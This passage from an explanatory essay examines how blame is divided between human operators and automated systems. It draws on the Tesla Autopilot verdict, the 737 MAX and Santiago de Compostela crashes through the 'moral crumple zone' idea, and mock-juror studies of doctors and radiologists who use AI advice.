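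Judge Beth Bloom refused to treat McGee as the only cause, because an injury can have several substantial causes. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on him and 33 percent on Tesla. The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had cleared Tesla. The driver in that case had been drinking and was among those suing, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander.

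The money doesn't follow the percentages. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 · 129 ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $243 million. McGee had already settled a separate case (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

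Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group supporting Tesla, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a carmaker met industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and someone else was mainly at fault. The last condition would protect too much, because if a product's defect is that it encourages carelessness, a careless user will nearly always bear the larger share of the fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict thrown out, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, which would be about $128 million. The foundation's fallback, a one-to-one ratio, would cut the punitive damages to about $43 million.

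Dividing fault lets a court recognise both a reckless driver and a poor design, which neither of the other approaches does easily. Under the British Act, McGee would have had no immunity, since Autopilot needs a supervising driver. But a jury sets the percentages by judgement, without a formula, so a manufacturer can't predict its share. The method also depends on records that the manufacturer often holds. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said didn't exist.

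### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The person protects the system and its makers, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her earlier history with Hwang traces the pattern back decades. In 1947 an American military aircraft flew itself from Newfoundland to England while most of the crew played cards and read. Autopilots did more of the flying in the following decades, but pilots remained responsible for accidents.

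The idea combines the claims that the person had little real control and that the blame fell on them rather than on people who had more control. A reader can check each claim separately.

Both 737 MAX crews had little effective control because MCAS kept reactivating while their instruments gave false readings, and nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. The Lion Air captain also handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing to keep the nose up. On the Ethiopian flight, the engines stayed at takeoff thrust, which helps explain why the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the trim wheel.

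Blame fell on the pilots only for a time. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that crews had in some cases not completely followed its procedures, and an American congressman suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Indonesia's investigators later listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, poor maintenance and the crew's handling. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, and accepted liability for compensating the Ethiopian victims' families. The pilots stopped serving as the crumple zone, probably because a second crash within five months made pilot error much harder to believe. Prosecutors charged only one person from Boeing, a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

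Francisco Garzón, who drove the train that derailed at Santiago de Compostela in 2013, had full control of its speed. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* notes that the phone call that distracted him was about which platform track to use at a later station, and that he and the guard could have discussed it while stopped at Santiago.

Others had decided how much would depend on the driver's attention. According to Crónica Económica, the contractors who planned the line's safety systems had identified the risk of derailment and had relied on the European control system to brake a speeding train. They warned that the older system left the risk uncovered. In June 2012 Andrés Cortabitarte, safety director at the track company Adif, let the operator disconnect the European system on these trains without assessing the risk. Bustos (2026) reports in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte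 (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* that the permission was initially for a month, but it lasted thirteen months, until the crash.

In July 2024 a court convicted both men of manslaughter and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison, as Spain in English's *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024) reports. On 23 January 2026 the provincial court in A Coruña upheld the driver's sentence and acquitted Cortabitarte. An early report, Bustos (2026), in *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, called the acquittal unanimous, but his fuller article describes a vote of two to one and a long dissent. The majority gave three reasons:

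1. No Spanish or European rule at the time clearly required a further risk assessment, so he had broken no duty.
2. Criminal law demands near-certainty about causes, and nobody could show that an assessment would have led to a working system that prevented the crash.
3. The court had to judge his decision by what people knew then.

The dissenting judge thought that European standards did require an assessment, and that skipping it had left the whole burden on the driver. The judgment is final. Ara's *Antonio Benítez* (2026), an interview with the victims' lawyer, describes the ruling as placing all responsibility on the driver. That is true of criminal responsibility, but the operator Renfe and its insurer still face more than €22 million in compensation.

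Garzón fits Elish's idea only partly, since he controlled the train and was careless, but the blame did narrow to him. Proving that a driver's missed braking point caused a derailment takes one step, while proving that a manager's missing assessment caused it takes several, and each step adds doubt. The evidence here was also difficult, since two experts testified that the European system would have stopped the train, although its track equipment ended short of the curve. Courts that require near-certainty will therefore tend to convict the person closest to the accident, even when judges have no wish to protect anyone. The Vaught case ended similarly, in that the nurse was convicted and the state did not punish the hospital.

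### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Woods and colleagues argued that an operator can be wrong both for following a machine's advice and for rejecting it. Two experiments with members of the public acting as jurors tested a similar claim.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

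When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage, even though they then provided standard care. One explanation is that jurors credit doctors both for giving standard care and for following the advice. A doctor who accepts standard advice does both, one who rejects it does neither, and one who receives unusual advice can do only one.

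In a randomised study in the journal NEJM AI, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The stories differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
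|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3 percent | 65.2 percent |
| AI missed it too | 50.0 percent | 63.5 percent |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9 percent | 78.7 percent |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding than for missing the same problem without AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong did not significantly protect the radiologist. Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI made mistakes, which suggests that many had assumed it was more accurate than it was.

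So radiologists are blamed for either choice when the patient comes to harm, but more for overruling the AI. At least half of the participants sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and almost three quarters or more sided against one who had overruled it. This supports the trap that Woods and colleagues describe. Real trials may end differently, because participants read a short story alone, whereas jurors hear experts and deliberate. Neither study included a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a needless operation, so the results can't show whether a radiologist who accepts every finding would be safer in court.
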